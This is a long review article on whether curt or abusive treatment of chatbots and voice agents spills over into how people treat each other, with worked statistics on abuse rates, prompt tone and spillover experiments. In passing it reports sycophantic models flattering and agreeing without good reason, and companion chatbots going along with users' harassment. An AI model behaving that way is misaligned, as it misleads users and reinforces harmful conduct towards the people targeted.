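# Whether the Way People Treat AI Affects the Way They Treat Other People

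## What is the worry, and what would count as evidence for it?

Conversational agents are programs and robots that people talk to in ordinary language. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, and the automated voices that answer company phone lines. People give them orders, usually bluntly, and some people insult them. Psychologists and other researchers disagree about whether any of this changes how users treat other people.

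The question is easiest to see in customer service, where callers often deal with a machine and then a person on the same call. A caller may swear at an automated agent that keeps getting the request wrong, then reach a human. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, describes a poll of 1,001 US adults in which 17 percent said they resort to profanity to get past an AI agent. Parloa, the company behind the poll, sells such agents. One call-centre worker in Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* complained, "I just got cut down at 9:30 in the morning", and blamed the AI that the caller had dealt with first. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* reports that some callers take other workers for bots, yell and hang up.

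Spillover is a change in how a person treats people, caused by an earlier interaction with a machine. The calls don't establish that this happened. The caller may have been furious with the company before dialling, or may be rude to everybody. Someone who shouts at a human they believe is a bot has mistaken who is listening, which is bad for the worker but need not mean that the caller's manners towards people have changed.

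In *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots*, Cahn and Schneier (2024) describe the general worry that people who spend their days giving instructions to chatbots might start talking to colleagues the same way. Chatbots work best with precise, bare instructions, such as "Draft a 250-word paragraph in my typical writing style", and hardly any boss would talk to an assistant like that. Cahn and Schneier say they don't know whether the habit will carry over for one user in a billion or for a large share of users.

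Their example contains no insult. Instrumental treatment means dealing with a partner only as a means to a result, with demands and little interest in return, and it can be civil. Abuse means insults, threats, sexual harassment or deliberate cruelty. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot treats it instrumentally at some point, so a small spillover from instrumental treatment could matter more in total than a large spillover from abuse.

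Another question is what people take the AI system to be. Tool framing means presenting or thinking of it as an instrument with no standpoint of its own. Being framing means presenting or thinking of it as someone, such as a companion or colleague, whatever it really is. Companies choose which framing to use. Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* against building systems that seem conscious, while the makers of companion apps sell something close to the opposite.

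The way language models are presented changes what people believe about them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. The companion video described the models as possible social partners with intentions. People who watched it credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, than the other groups did. The tool video did not change those beliefs, probably because most adults already think of language models in roughly that way.

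Users can still feel differently about an AI from how a company presents it. Borges, an engineer, gave an agent a name, an avatar, a phone number and a place in his friends' group chats, using the same Claude model that other people use through a plain text box. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) includes the line "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." The paper draws on one builder's experience and twelve interviews, so it illustrates this difference without measuring it. How people see an AI also doesn't determine how they treat it, since they can be polite to one they consider a tool or cruel to one they consider a companion.

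### From social actors to norm leakage

For thirty years the standard finding in this field was that people carry habits from dealing with other people over to machines, the reverse of the effect at issue here. In 1994 Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published an experiment with thirty Stanford students. A desktop computer taught each student some facts about American culture, gave a test, and then displayed praise of its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, some on the same machine, some on an identical machine in another room and some on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6 on the study's index, compared with 4.5 for those who used the other machine. People are similarly more positive when a teacher asks them face to face how a lesson went.

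Nass and colleagues used the phrase "computers are social actors" for the general claim that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give off social cues, without believing that the machines have feelings. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass extended the claim to television and other media. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things showed rich social behaviour, so people respond socially before they reflect.

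Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and did not reproduce that finding. The average score was 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar concludes that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new, but also raises the possibility that participants were polite in both rooms because people now assume that all computers are connected. The scores fit this second explanation, since both new averages are close to the old polite score and well above the old frank one. But comparing raw scores between American students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 is unreliable, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

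Chatbots offer far more social cues than a desktop tutor did, so the more useful evidence compares agents with people directly. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which participants dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well. Participants trusted and coordinated with the two about equally, but they were less generous towards agents and less morally engaged, for example feeling less guilt. So people apply some social rules to machines and drop others, including those that restrain selfishness. Courtesy towards AI also seems to fade with use. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work in which it declined over an interaction, and faster than it does between people.

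Other research that *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reviews suggests that the same users also tend to be more direct and commanding with AI than with people. If people now talk this way for part of each day, the old direction of influence might reverse, with communicative habits that people acquire with AI passing into their dealings with one another. Gu, Chen and colleagues call this norm leakage in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, a 2026 article in *Communications Psychology*.

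In their account, a user finds that a terse command works as well as a polite request, so politeness becomes optional. The model complies and is often sycophantic, meaning that it flatters and agrees without good reason. Because the user meets no resistance and never has to smooth anything over, curtness keeps working and becomes a habit. The user then becomes curt with people too, who seem slow or difficult by comparison. Training may reinforce this pattern, since developers tune models on users' ratings and users tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

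Gu and colleagues rely on older research into behavioural spillover for the last step, from habit to carryover. One finding is that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. People like to be consistent, and they infer their own standards from their behaviour. Carryover is also more likely when two settings are similar, and talking to a chatbot is much more like talking to a person than typing commands into a terminal was.

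Gu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They grant that some people may practise patience with AI, and that text messaging was already making everyone brisker. They also leave open a difficulty for designers, who can't tell from norm leakage alone whether it is worse to frame AI as a tool or as a being. Carryover should depend on how much curtness people practise and how much of it transfers. Framing AI as a tool plausibly increases the practice, because people give tools commands, but reduces the transfer, because a tool doesn't feel like a person. Framing it as a being does the reverse.

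### Four rival predictions

Norm leakage is one form of the prediction that instrumental habits carry over from AI to people. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, call the general mechanism "practice", meaning that doing something with AI leads a person to do more of it with people. In their example, an angry user insults a chatbot, gets only mild replies, and over time starts lashing out at people too. They expect the effect to be stronger when the user sees the AI as having a mind, because the user is then drawing on the same mental model that guides conduct towards humans. Practising kindness with AI can also make a user kinder to people.

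Machines that display feelings and social skill may also shift people's idea of what a human is towards the machine, so that actual humans seem less special and mistreating them seems less serious. Psychologists call such a shift of one judgement towards another assimilation, and Kim and McGill have tested it in experiments on humanlike agents. Under this account, a user who is always kind to a companion app could be affected as much as one who bullies it.

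Venting at an AI might instead spare other people the user's anger. Guingrich and Graziano call this "relief". In their example, the same angry user rants at the chatbot, feels better and is gentler with everyone else. One designer has proposed robots that react to pain for this purpose, on the theory that a robot that reacts relieves more anger than a pillow can. Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical, mainly because earlier research on catharsis suggests the opposite.

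On the compartmentalisation view, how people treat AI does not affect how they treat each other, because they keep separate rules for machines and humans. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, find little evidence that abuse of assistants carries over into real life, and compare the alarm with earlier fears about violent video games. They cite a study of people who insulted an early chatbot, Jabberwacky, whose investigators concluded that "users were aware their words were harmless." According to *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, later versions of the social-actors theory hold that people use scripts specific to media, not the scripts they use with humans, which gives this view some support. Lima and Morisseau concede, however, that people now communicate with each other through interfaces much like the ones they use for bots,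 which could make the two harder to keep separate.

Proponents of these views rarely spell out what follows for each framing. The most natural readings are these:

| Prediction | Under tool framing | Under being framing |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental habits carry over | More curtness to carry over, but a weaker link to people | Less curtness, but whatever people practise, kind or cruel, transfers more readily |
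| Humanlike machines lower the standing of people | Little or no effect | People seem less human, even to courteous users |
| Venting at machines spares people | Some relief at most, as with a pillow | More relief, because the agent seems to react |
| People compartmentalise | No effect | No effect, so long as users keep the boundary in mind |

The most informative case is a polite user of a humanlike companion, who should become kinder to people if habits carry over but think less of them if assimilation is at work. An experiment that only compares rude users with polite ones would miss the effect of assimilation.

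### What a test needs

The first thing to look for in a study is random assignment. Lima and Morisseau mention a study in which people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive in their tweets generally. Spillover could explain this, but so could the fact that some people are abusive towards both robots and people. If chance decides who deals with the machine, or which framing they see, such people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Random assignment does make the situation less realistic, because a participant told to scold a chatbot may not be in the same state of mind as one who chose to.

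The experimenter then has to measure how the participant later treats a different person. The participant's tone with the bot is not evidence of spillover, and neither is their general opinion of humanity, though a change in opinion might explain a change in conduct. The participant must also believe that the other party is human, or the experiment only measures more behaviour towards machines. A difference in conduct two minutes afterwards could reflect a passing mood, whereas norm leakage is a claim about habits, which take weeks to form.

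Experimenters most often leave out the third requirement, a control group with no interaction at all. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) had all participants talk to GPT-4, but told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. Those told it was an AI later judged a stranger's work more harshly. Believing they had talked to an AI may have made people harsher, or believing they had talked to a human may have made others kinder. The study can't distinguish between these explanations without a group that talked to nobody. *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) has a similar problem. The clear difference it found was between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it, and its neutral group also used ChatGPT.

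The human-partner comparison is still useful for learning what happens when a chatbot replaces a conversation someone would otherwise have had with a person. A good experiment would include both comparisons. To test the venting prediction, it would also need to make people angry first and then have some of them just wait, because anger fades by itself.

Two measures of size recur in this research. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose people who have used a chatbot rate a stranger's work at 5.5 out of 10 on average, people who haven't rate it at 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2. Then

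$$d = \frac{6.0 - 5.5}{2} = 0.25$$

That is close to the 0.24 that Tey and colleagues found. The effect is small. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen member of the harsher group would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

The odds ratio suits outcomes that either happen or don't. Suppose 30 of 100 callers insult a human agent after dealing with a bot, and 20 of 100 do so after going straight to the human. The odds of an insult are 30/70 (about 0.43) in the first group and 20/80 (0.25) in the second, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In this example, 50 percent more callers were insulting in the first group, but an odds ratio of 1.7 is easy to misread as 70 percent more.

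Small effects also make null results hard to interpret. Heyselaar calculated that 128 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.5. Detecting a d of 0.24 with the same reliability takes about 550. The politeness replication found a d of −0.03, which makes an effect as large as the one from 1994 very unlikely, but its margin of error still includes a d of about 0.3 in either direction. To show that people compartmentalise, a study would need to be large enough to rule out any effect worth worrying about.

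## How often do people abuse conversational agents, and why?

Estimates of how often people abuse conversational agents range from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. Part of this variation reflects real differences between agents, but much of it comes from what researchers count. Some count comments, while others count conversations or people. Searches for swear words also pick up swearing that isn't aimed at the agent.

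### What the figures count

The highest rates of abuse come from old studies. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites earlier studies of chatbots, virtual characters and robots in which 10 percent to over 40 percent of people's comments were abusive. When one school tried out a virtual agent, nearly 40 percent of the students abused it, often with sexual remarks. Agents of that period had few practical uses, so people probably talked to them largely for amusement.

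People now use chatbots mainly to get things done, and they seem to be hostile much less often. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on its consumer website in April and May 2026. An AI model classified the user's tone as rude, meaning dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning, in 0.9 percent of conversations. It classified the tone as blunt in 81.5 percent, neutral in 11.6 percent, polite in 5.6 percent and deferential in 0.4 percent.

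Anthropic had already removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total, and these may have included some of the worst abuse. The labels "blunt" and "neutral" are also hard to tell apart, since both describe users who leave out words like "please", so it is safer to combine them. Together they cover about 93 percent of conversations, in which the user was neither hostile nor courteous.

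Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for mistreatment in 777,453 English conversations from 2023. The logs come mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over 1.5 million user messages: a list of hostile phrases, and OpenAI's filter for harmful content. At least one detector flagged about 5 percent of messages. After checking samples to see how often the detectors were wrong, they estimated that 0.9 percent of messages really mistreated the assistant. (The match with the Claude figure is a coincidence, because one counts messages and the other counts conversations.)

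That 0.9 percent includes jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model drop its rules, and pressure to write sexual content, so much of it isn't abuse in the ordinary sense. The error rates that Zeng and colleagues give for each category imply that swearing, insults and threats aimed at the assistant made up only about 0.13 percent of messages, or one in 800. Their two detectors also missed some mistreatment. Among 29 messages that neither flagged, a human reader found four cases, all attempts to press the model into role-play or other content. The true total could therefore be well above 0.9 percent, but 29 messages are too few to estimate how far above.

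A much larger number appeared in the news in November 2026, when Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported a claim by the company Searchable that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. This is a commercial firm's count of swear words and insults, not academic research. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, the sample was 8 million messages that users had shared voluntarily, and such users may not be typical. Counting words is also unreliable. When Zeng and colleagues checked messages that matched their own list of swear words, only 11.5 percent were profanity directed at the assistant. The others included fiction, role-play and pasted text.

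Even so, a third of users is compatible with a rate of about 1 percent of conversations. Suppose every conversation has a 0.9 percent chance of being rude. The chance that someone is rude at least once in 45 conversations is

$$1 - 0.991^{45} \approx 0.33$$

In reality, some users are rude far more often than others, so it would take more conversations than that for a third of users to be rude at least once. But regular users have plenty of conversations in a year. Many people probably lose their temper with a chatbot occasionally, even though very few do in any given conversation.

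### Why people do it

The most common trigger seems to be a failed task. The Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) cites Searchable's finding that in 52 percent of hostile cases, the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8 percent followed a refusal or a lecture.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at the reply before each user message. Their phrase list flagged 3.2 percent of messages sent right after the model apologized, compared with 1.7 percent of other messages. After they adjusted for factors such as conversation length, the odds of a flagged message were about 1.6 times as high after an apology and 2.0 times as high after a refusal. More than half of the apologies came without a real answer, so an apology was often just a sign that the model had failed to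 help.

These are correlations, and difficult requests probably cause both apologies and anger. The result for refusals also includes people who asked for forbidden content, were refused and pushed again, which is closer to persistence than to abuse. But frustration does seem to build up during a conversation. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share flagged for swearing, insults or threats rose from 0.5 percent at the second message to 1.25 percent at the twelfth.

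Users usually don't abuse an agent when it fails. Shao and colleagues found some error, misunderstanding or other friction in 49.7 percent of the Claude conversations, but classed less than 1 percent as rude. Most users who ran into friction corrected the model or reworded their request.

Other people mistreat agents because they are curious about the agents' limits. In the Arena logs, jailbreaks and similar pressure were most common in the user's first message, at 1.1 percent, and half as common in the second. Someone who opens with a jailbreak can't be reacting to anything the model did in that conversation. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts, so many of these users had copied their text from somewhere. Strait and colleagues describe a physical example from 2007, when staff at a technology website laughed as they hit and strangled a toy robot called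 Pleo to see how it would respond. Some children who hit robots in public may also be experimenting.

People find it easier to abuse an agent when they attribute little mind to it, meaning little thought, feeling or consciousness. They have less reason to hold back if they think there is nobody to hurt. Strait and colleagues cite experiments in which people empathised less with robots that looked less human, and were more willing to abuse a robot than a person. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that people swear more with chatbots than with other people, and that consumers behave less ethically when the victim doesn't seem to be human.

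But abusers sometimes treat the agent as more than an object. One of the students asked the virtual agent whether it was a lesbian, which makes sense only if the student was treating it as a woman, at least in play. Someone can be sure that an agent has no feelings and still enjoy insulting it as if it did.

Anonymity probably contributes too, because people are generally less inhibited online. It can't be necessary, since those students abused the agent under supervision.

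The last cause is that abuse normally has no consequences. A person who is insulted may argue, leave or tell others. Most agents do none of this, and some play along. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined dialogues between users and companion chatbots and found that users started most of the harmful exchanges, while the chatbots went along with about 45 percent of the harassment. A few companies have begun to impose consequences, as Anthropic did with its ban on sustained cruelty. None of these studies varied only the consequences, so it is hard to say how much of the abuse is due to the lack of them.

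### People who are hostile to everyone

Some users are hostile before the agent has done anything. In the Arena logs, the share of conversations containing harassment ranged from 0.5 percent for the least abused model to 7.2 percent for the most abused. The models differed most in the harassment they received in the first message, before they could have provoked the user. After Zeng and colleagues removed duplicate openings, that rate still varied about fifteenfold between models, compared with about sevenfold for later messages. They think different models attract different users, and that "uncensored" models attract the most hostile ones.

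The same problem affects Strait and colleagues' study of abusive tweets, mentioned earlier. They searched Twitter for messages to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own accounts. They picked 20 users who had sent a robot an abusive tweet and 20 who had sent a non-abusive one. For each user, they collected 25 other tweets from before the tweet to the robot and 25 from after it. They counted a tweet as abusive if it was dehumanising, which included sexual objectification, racism, general insults and threats.

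On average, 15 percent of the other tweets from users who had abused a robot were abusive, compared with 3 percent for the other users. This is a large effect (d = 1.07). With only 40 people, its exact size is uncertain, but the direction is believable.

Strait and colleagues offer two explanations other than spillover. The abusive users may have had antisocial personalities, or they may have been in a bad mood when they wrote all these tweets. The study can't separate these possibilities from spillover, especially because it combined tweets from before and after the message to the robot. One tweet to a robot would also be a very small cause for such a large difference.

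An invented example shows how strong a correlation can be without any spillover. Suppose 10 percent of people are generally hostile. Half of them abuse chatbots, and 30 percent of them abuse colleagues. Among everyone else, 5 percent abuse chatbots and 5 percent colleagues. Within each group, abusing a chatbot has no effect on how a person treats colleagues.

In a population of 1,000, 50 hostile people and 45 others would then abuse chatbots. About 17 of those 95 (18 percent) would also abuse colleagues, compared with about 6 percent of the 905 people who do not abuse chatbots. In a survey, chatbot abusers would therefore be roughly three times as likely as other people to abuse colleagues, even though stopping them from abusing chatbots would not protect anyone.

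People who abuse machines may already be people who treat others badly, and a larger sample doesn't solve this selection problem. Researchers could follow the same people over time and check whether they treat others worse after they start abusing machines. That would account for stable personality, but not for something temporary, such as a bad month at work, that could make someone treat both machines and people worse. Random assignment accounts for both explanations.

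### Does rudeness get better answers?

Curtness is far more common than abuse, and ordinary users may have a practical reason for it. Even outright rudeness seemed to improve accuracy in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The tones ranged from very polite, with openings such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", to very rude, with openings such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." Over ten runs, average accuracy rose with each step towards rudeness, from 80.8 percent for the politest versions to 84.8 percent for the rudest.

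Four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar reported that the difference was statistically significant, but they compared repeated runs of the same questions, so their result was consistent for those 50 questions and might not hold for others.

The steady advantage for rudeness disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50-question test on GPT-4o again, in a second paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*. This time, very polite prompts scored 82.2 percent and very rude ones 82.6 percent, with neutral prompts lowest at 80.4 percent.

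Earlier results were also mixed. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) describes a study in English, Chinese and Japanese in which impolite prompts generally reduced accuracy, very polite ones didn't reliably help, and the best level of politeness depended on the language.

Dobariya and Kumar also tried a larger test in 2026, with 570 questions from a standard benchmark covering 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, then tested the same four models on 570 questions from that benchmark, with newly worded prompts and an instruction to reason step by step. These are the average scores from the two papers, in percent correct:

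| Model | First test: neutral | First test: very rude | First test: threatening | Step-by-step test: neutral | Step-by-step test: very rude | Step-by-step test: threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

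For three of the four models, threats helped in one test and hurt in the other. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in the first test but did not lower it in the second. The exact wording and the instruction to reason seem to matter more than whether a prompt is rude. GPT-5-nano is newer than GPT-4o, so its drop in the first test counts against the idea that newer models ignore tone. All four models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so these results may not apply to those.

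The step-by-step test was mainly about cost. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so longer answers cost more. Tone changed the average length of answers by up to 44.3 percent within a model, while accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language gets shorter answers while politeness gets longer ones.

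Rude prompts do not always produce shorter answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers to threats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35 percent more for rude prompts than for neutral ones. The rude prompts also included requests for short answers, with phrases such as "give any extra text" (as something not to do) and "without any useless commentary", so a polite request for brevity might work just as well.

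葉 reports that in Searchable's data, users solved their problem in 24 percent of cases when they insulted the chatbot and in 35 percent when they didn't. The insults may have had no effect, since people tend to swear when a problem is already proving hard to solve.

None of this gives users a good reason to insult a model, but they have a reason to be blunt, since a bare request takes less typing and usually works about as well as a courteous one. They may also believe that rudeness works, since *Fortune* ran the headline about being mean to ChatGPT in November 2026, months after the advantage had failed to reappear. Dobariya and Kumar warned in their first paper that insulting prompts "may contribute to harmful communication norms".

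## Does using an AI as an instrument make people harsher to others?

People who type bare orders to a chatbot usually aren't angry with it, so the worry about norm leakage is mainly about habits that look harmless. Four teams have run relevant experiments. Each team randomly assigned participants to different kinds of exchange, then measured how the participants dealt with somebody else. All four found that this behavior differed depending on the first exchange.

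Only one of the four teams told people how to treat an AI. The other three varied whether people thought they were dealing with an AI or a human, and let them behave as they liked. Those three experiments therefore test the effect of dealing with a machine instead of a person, which includes treating it as an instrument but also other things, such as missing out on a pleasant chat.

### Rating a stranger's joke

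Tey and colleagues ran the study closest to everyday chatbot use. Each participant had two and a half minutes to work with a partner on a funny caption for a photo, and the ten best captions had a chance of winning $25. Some participants thought their partner was an AI, and the others thought it was another participant called Alex. Everyone actually worked with GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions when it played Alex so that it would write like a person.

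Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, from 1 (very poor) to 10 (exceptional). The caption was "Im bearly full!" [sic]. In the first study (500 participants), those who thought they had worked with an AI gave it lower ratings (d = 0.24). In the second (761 participants), each person gave one rating for Taylor to see and one for the researchers only, and the effects were 0.24 for the public ratings and 0.21 for the private ones. Because these effects were so similar, tact can't explain much of the gap, and the AI group seems to have liked the joke less.

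A d of 0.24 still means that the two groups gave mostly similar ratings. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, the overlap between the curves is

$$2\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right) = 2\Phi(-0.12) \approx 0.90$$

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The curves share about 90 percent of their area, and the average person in the AI group was about as generous as someone at the 40th percentile of the other group. Taylor could not have guessed from one rating which group the rater was in. A driver or an online seller who collects hundreds of ratings might notice a shift of that size, if it lasted.

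Both groups were equally confident that Taylor was human, so suspicion that Taylor was a bot too doesn't explain the difference between them. Tey and colleagues also had 946 other people judge captions from both groups, and these judges found them equally funny, so the explanation isn't that the AI wrote better jokes than "Alex" and made Taylor's look worse. The analysis of the second study left out nearly a third of the participants because they failed a comprehension check, but including everyone produced the same pattern.

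GPT-4 scored the participants' chat messages on several qualities. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding (a standardised difference of 0.53) and more instrumental (0.41), and they had their partner write more of the captions. They also expressed less positive emotion (0.26) and slightly less interest in their partner (0.08). The difference in politeness was 0.05 and could easily be chance. Human coders found the same pattern.

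People used the AI as an instrument without being rude to it, then judged a stranger's work more harshly, as norm leakage predicts. The experiment doesn't establish Tey and colleagues' conclusion that the demanding attitude spilled over. The label changed both the chat and the later rating, but that doesn't show that the chat caused the rating. Someone who has just laughed with Alex may be in a better mood and find Taylor's joke funnier, however many demands they made.

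A direct test would tell everyone that their partner is an AI, then assign some people to give it bare orders and others to work with it as a colleague. If the first group rated Taylor lower, the way people treat the AI would matter. If both groups gave the same ratings, the earlier difference would be explained by the AI label or by the good mood that comes from human company.

### Cooperating with a stranger for money

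People don't gain or lose money by giving an opinion about a joke, so an experiment with money at stake is a useful addition. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates and least by cooperating while the other defects, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Across two studies, 4,171 people made 83,411 of these choices.

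Each participant first played ten rounds against a computer program. Harrell and Traeger told some of them that this partner was a bot and others that it was a person. The program followed one of four strategies, which chance also decided:

- It always cooperated.
- It always defected.
- It chose at random.
- It played tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous choice.

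Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, whom the instructions truthfully described as another participant. Only these later rounds test for spillover.

People cooperated less with a supposed bot in the first game. This fits a review by Zhou and colleagues, which found a medium-to-large drop in sharing and other helpful behaviour when the partner is an agent. People who had played a supposed bot also cooperated less with the real person afterwards, which is a new finding. The table gives odds ratios for cooperation, so numbers below 1 mean less cooperation.

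| Comparison | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First game: supposed bot vs supposed human | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Second game: after a supposed bot vs after a supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Second game: after tit for tat vs after random choices | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Second game: after constant cooperation vs after random choices | 1.86 | 1.60 |

To see what an odds ratio of 0.48 means, suppose that 60 percent of people cooperate after playing a supposed human. Their odds of cooperating are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. For people who have played a supposed bot, the odds and the matching percentage are then

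$$1.5 \times 0.48 = 0.72, \qquad \frac{0.72}{1 + 0.72} \approx 0.42$$

Cooperation would fall from 60 percent to about 42 percent. With the odds ratio of 0.74 from Study 2, it would fall only to about 53 percent. (The statistical models estimate the change for a given individual. The change in a group's average would be somewhat smaller, because people who nearly always or nearly never cooperate move little.)

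The smaller figure, from Study 2, is more trustworthy. In Study 1, Harrell and Traeger paired people from the same condition, so people who had just played a bot were paired with each other, and each one's reluctance to cooperate would have encouraged the other's. These participants were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real, so some may have treated a person badly because they thought they were playing another program. Study 2 paired people regardless of their earlier condition, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. A gap in cooperation remained, but in percentage points it was less than half as large.

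The first partner's behaviour also strongly affected how people played the second game. After tit for tat, people started much more cooperatively. After constant defection, they started about as cooperatively as people whose partner had chosen at random, but cooperated less from the third or fourth round onwards. These effects were about as strong when the first partner was a supposed human as when it was a supposed bot. Gu and colleagues cite the lower cooperation after playing with defecting bots as support for norm leakage, but it also followed defection by a supposed human, so it isn't specific to AI.

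The label and the strategy had separate effects, so their odds ratios can be multiplied. In Study 2, the combined odds ratio for a tit-for-tat bot compared with a random human is 0.74 × 1.93, or about 1.4. By this estimate, people who had played a bot that returned their cooperation started the second game more cooperative than people who had played a random human. The benefit of a tit-for-tat partner had disappeared by the fifth round of that game.

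Harrell and Traeger think the label works through empathy. In Study 2, they told people whether their first partner was a bot or a person, then asked seven questions before the game began about compassion for the partner and efforts to see the world through its eyes. People who expected a bot scored 0.91 points lower. Adding this measure to the analysis raised the odds ratio for the second game from 0.74 to 0.82, which means empathy accounts for about a third of the effect on a logarithmic scale.

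That third is uncertain, because the study didn't randomly assign how much empathy people felt. Someone who feels compassion for "Robot M" may be a kind person who cooperates with everybody, and Harrell and Traeger didn't measure people's general empathy beforehand. The analysis also uses empathy towards the first partner, so it isn't evidence that people felt less for the human who came next. As another possible explanation, Harrell and Traeger suggest that going from a bot to a human makes the second game feel less predictable. People who thought both partners were human had no such change to adjust to.

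Harrell and Traeger adjusted their main estimates for how much each participant had cooperated in the first game, which they call baseline behaviour. But participants already knew by then whether they were facing a bot, and this knowledge had changed how they played. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can bias the results, even in a randomised experiment.

Suppose that 100 people play their first game with a bot and another 100 play theirs with a supposed human, and that each group has 50 generous and 50 guarded people. In the first game, all the generous people cooperate, whoever their partner is. None of the guarded people cooperate with the bot, but half cooperate with the supposed human. In the second game, 80 percent of generous people and 40 percent of guarded people cooperate, regardless of whom they played first, so there is no spillover from the first game.

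The comparison can be limited to people who cooperated in the first game. In the bot group, these are the 50 generous people, and 80 percent of them cooperate again. In the human group, they are 50 generous people and 25 guarded ones, and about 67 percent of these 75 cooperate again. After this adjustment, playing a bot seems to make people more cooperative, even though it had no effect.

If the real experiment resembles this example, the adjustment made the odds ratios understate the harm. Under other assumptions, they could overstate it. Comparing how often the randomly assigned groups cooperated in the second game, without adjusting for the first, would avoid the problem.

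The adjustment for first-game behavior matters especially for norm leakage, which depends on practice. People exploited an always-cooperative bot more than they exploited an always-cooperative human. If practice at exploiting a partner carries over, these people should have been the worst partners in the second game. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that the bot label did more harm after some strategies than after others. But they compared people who had behaved similarly in the first game, which would remove much of any effect of practice. The result is better evidence that the label itself mattered than that a habit carried over.

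### Letting a wrongdoer off

*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happens when an AI treats people badly. Participants first received an unfair share of money or tasks, supposedly decided by either an AI or a person. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had been unfair to somebody else. Psychologists count this as prosocial because the punisher gives something up to uphold a rule that benefits others.

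In all four experiments, fewer people punished the wrongdoer after an AI had been unfair to them than after a human had. The odds ratios in the last column follow from the percentages.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair AI | Punished after unfair human | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% | 0.57 |
| 2a | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% | 0.49 |
| 2b | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% | 0.53 |
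| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 0.52 |

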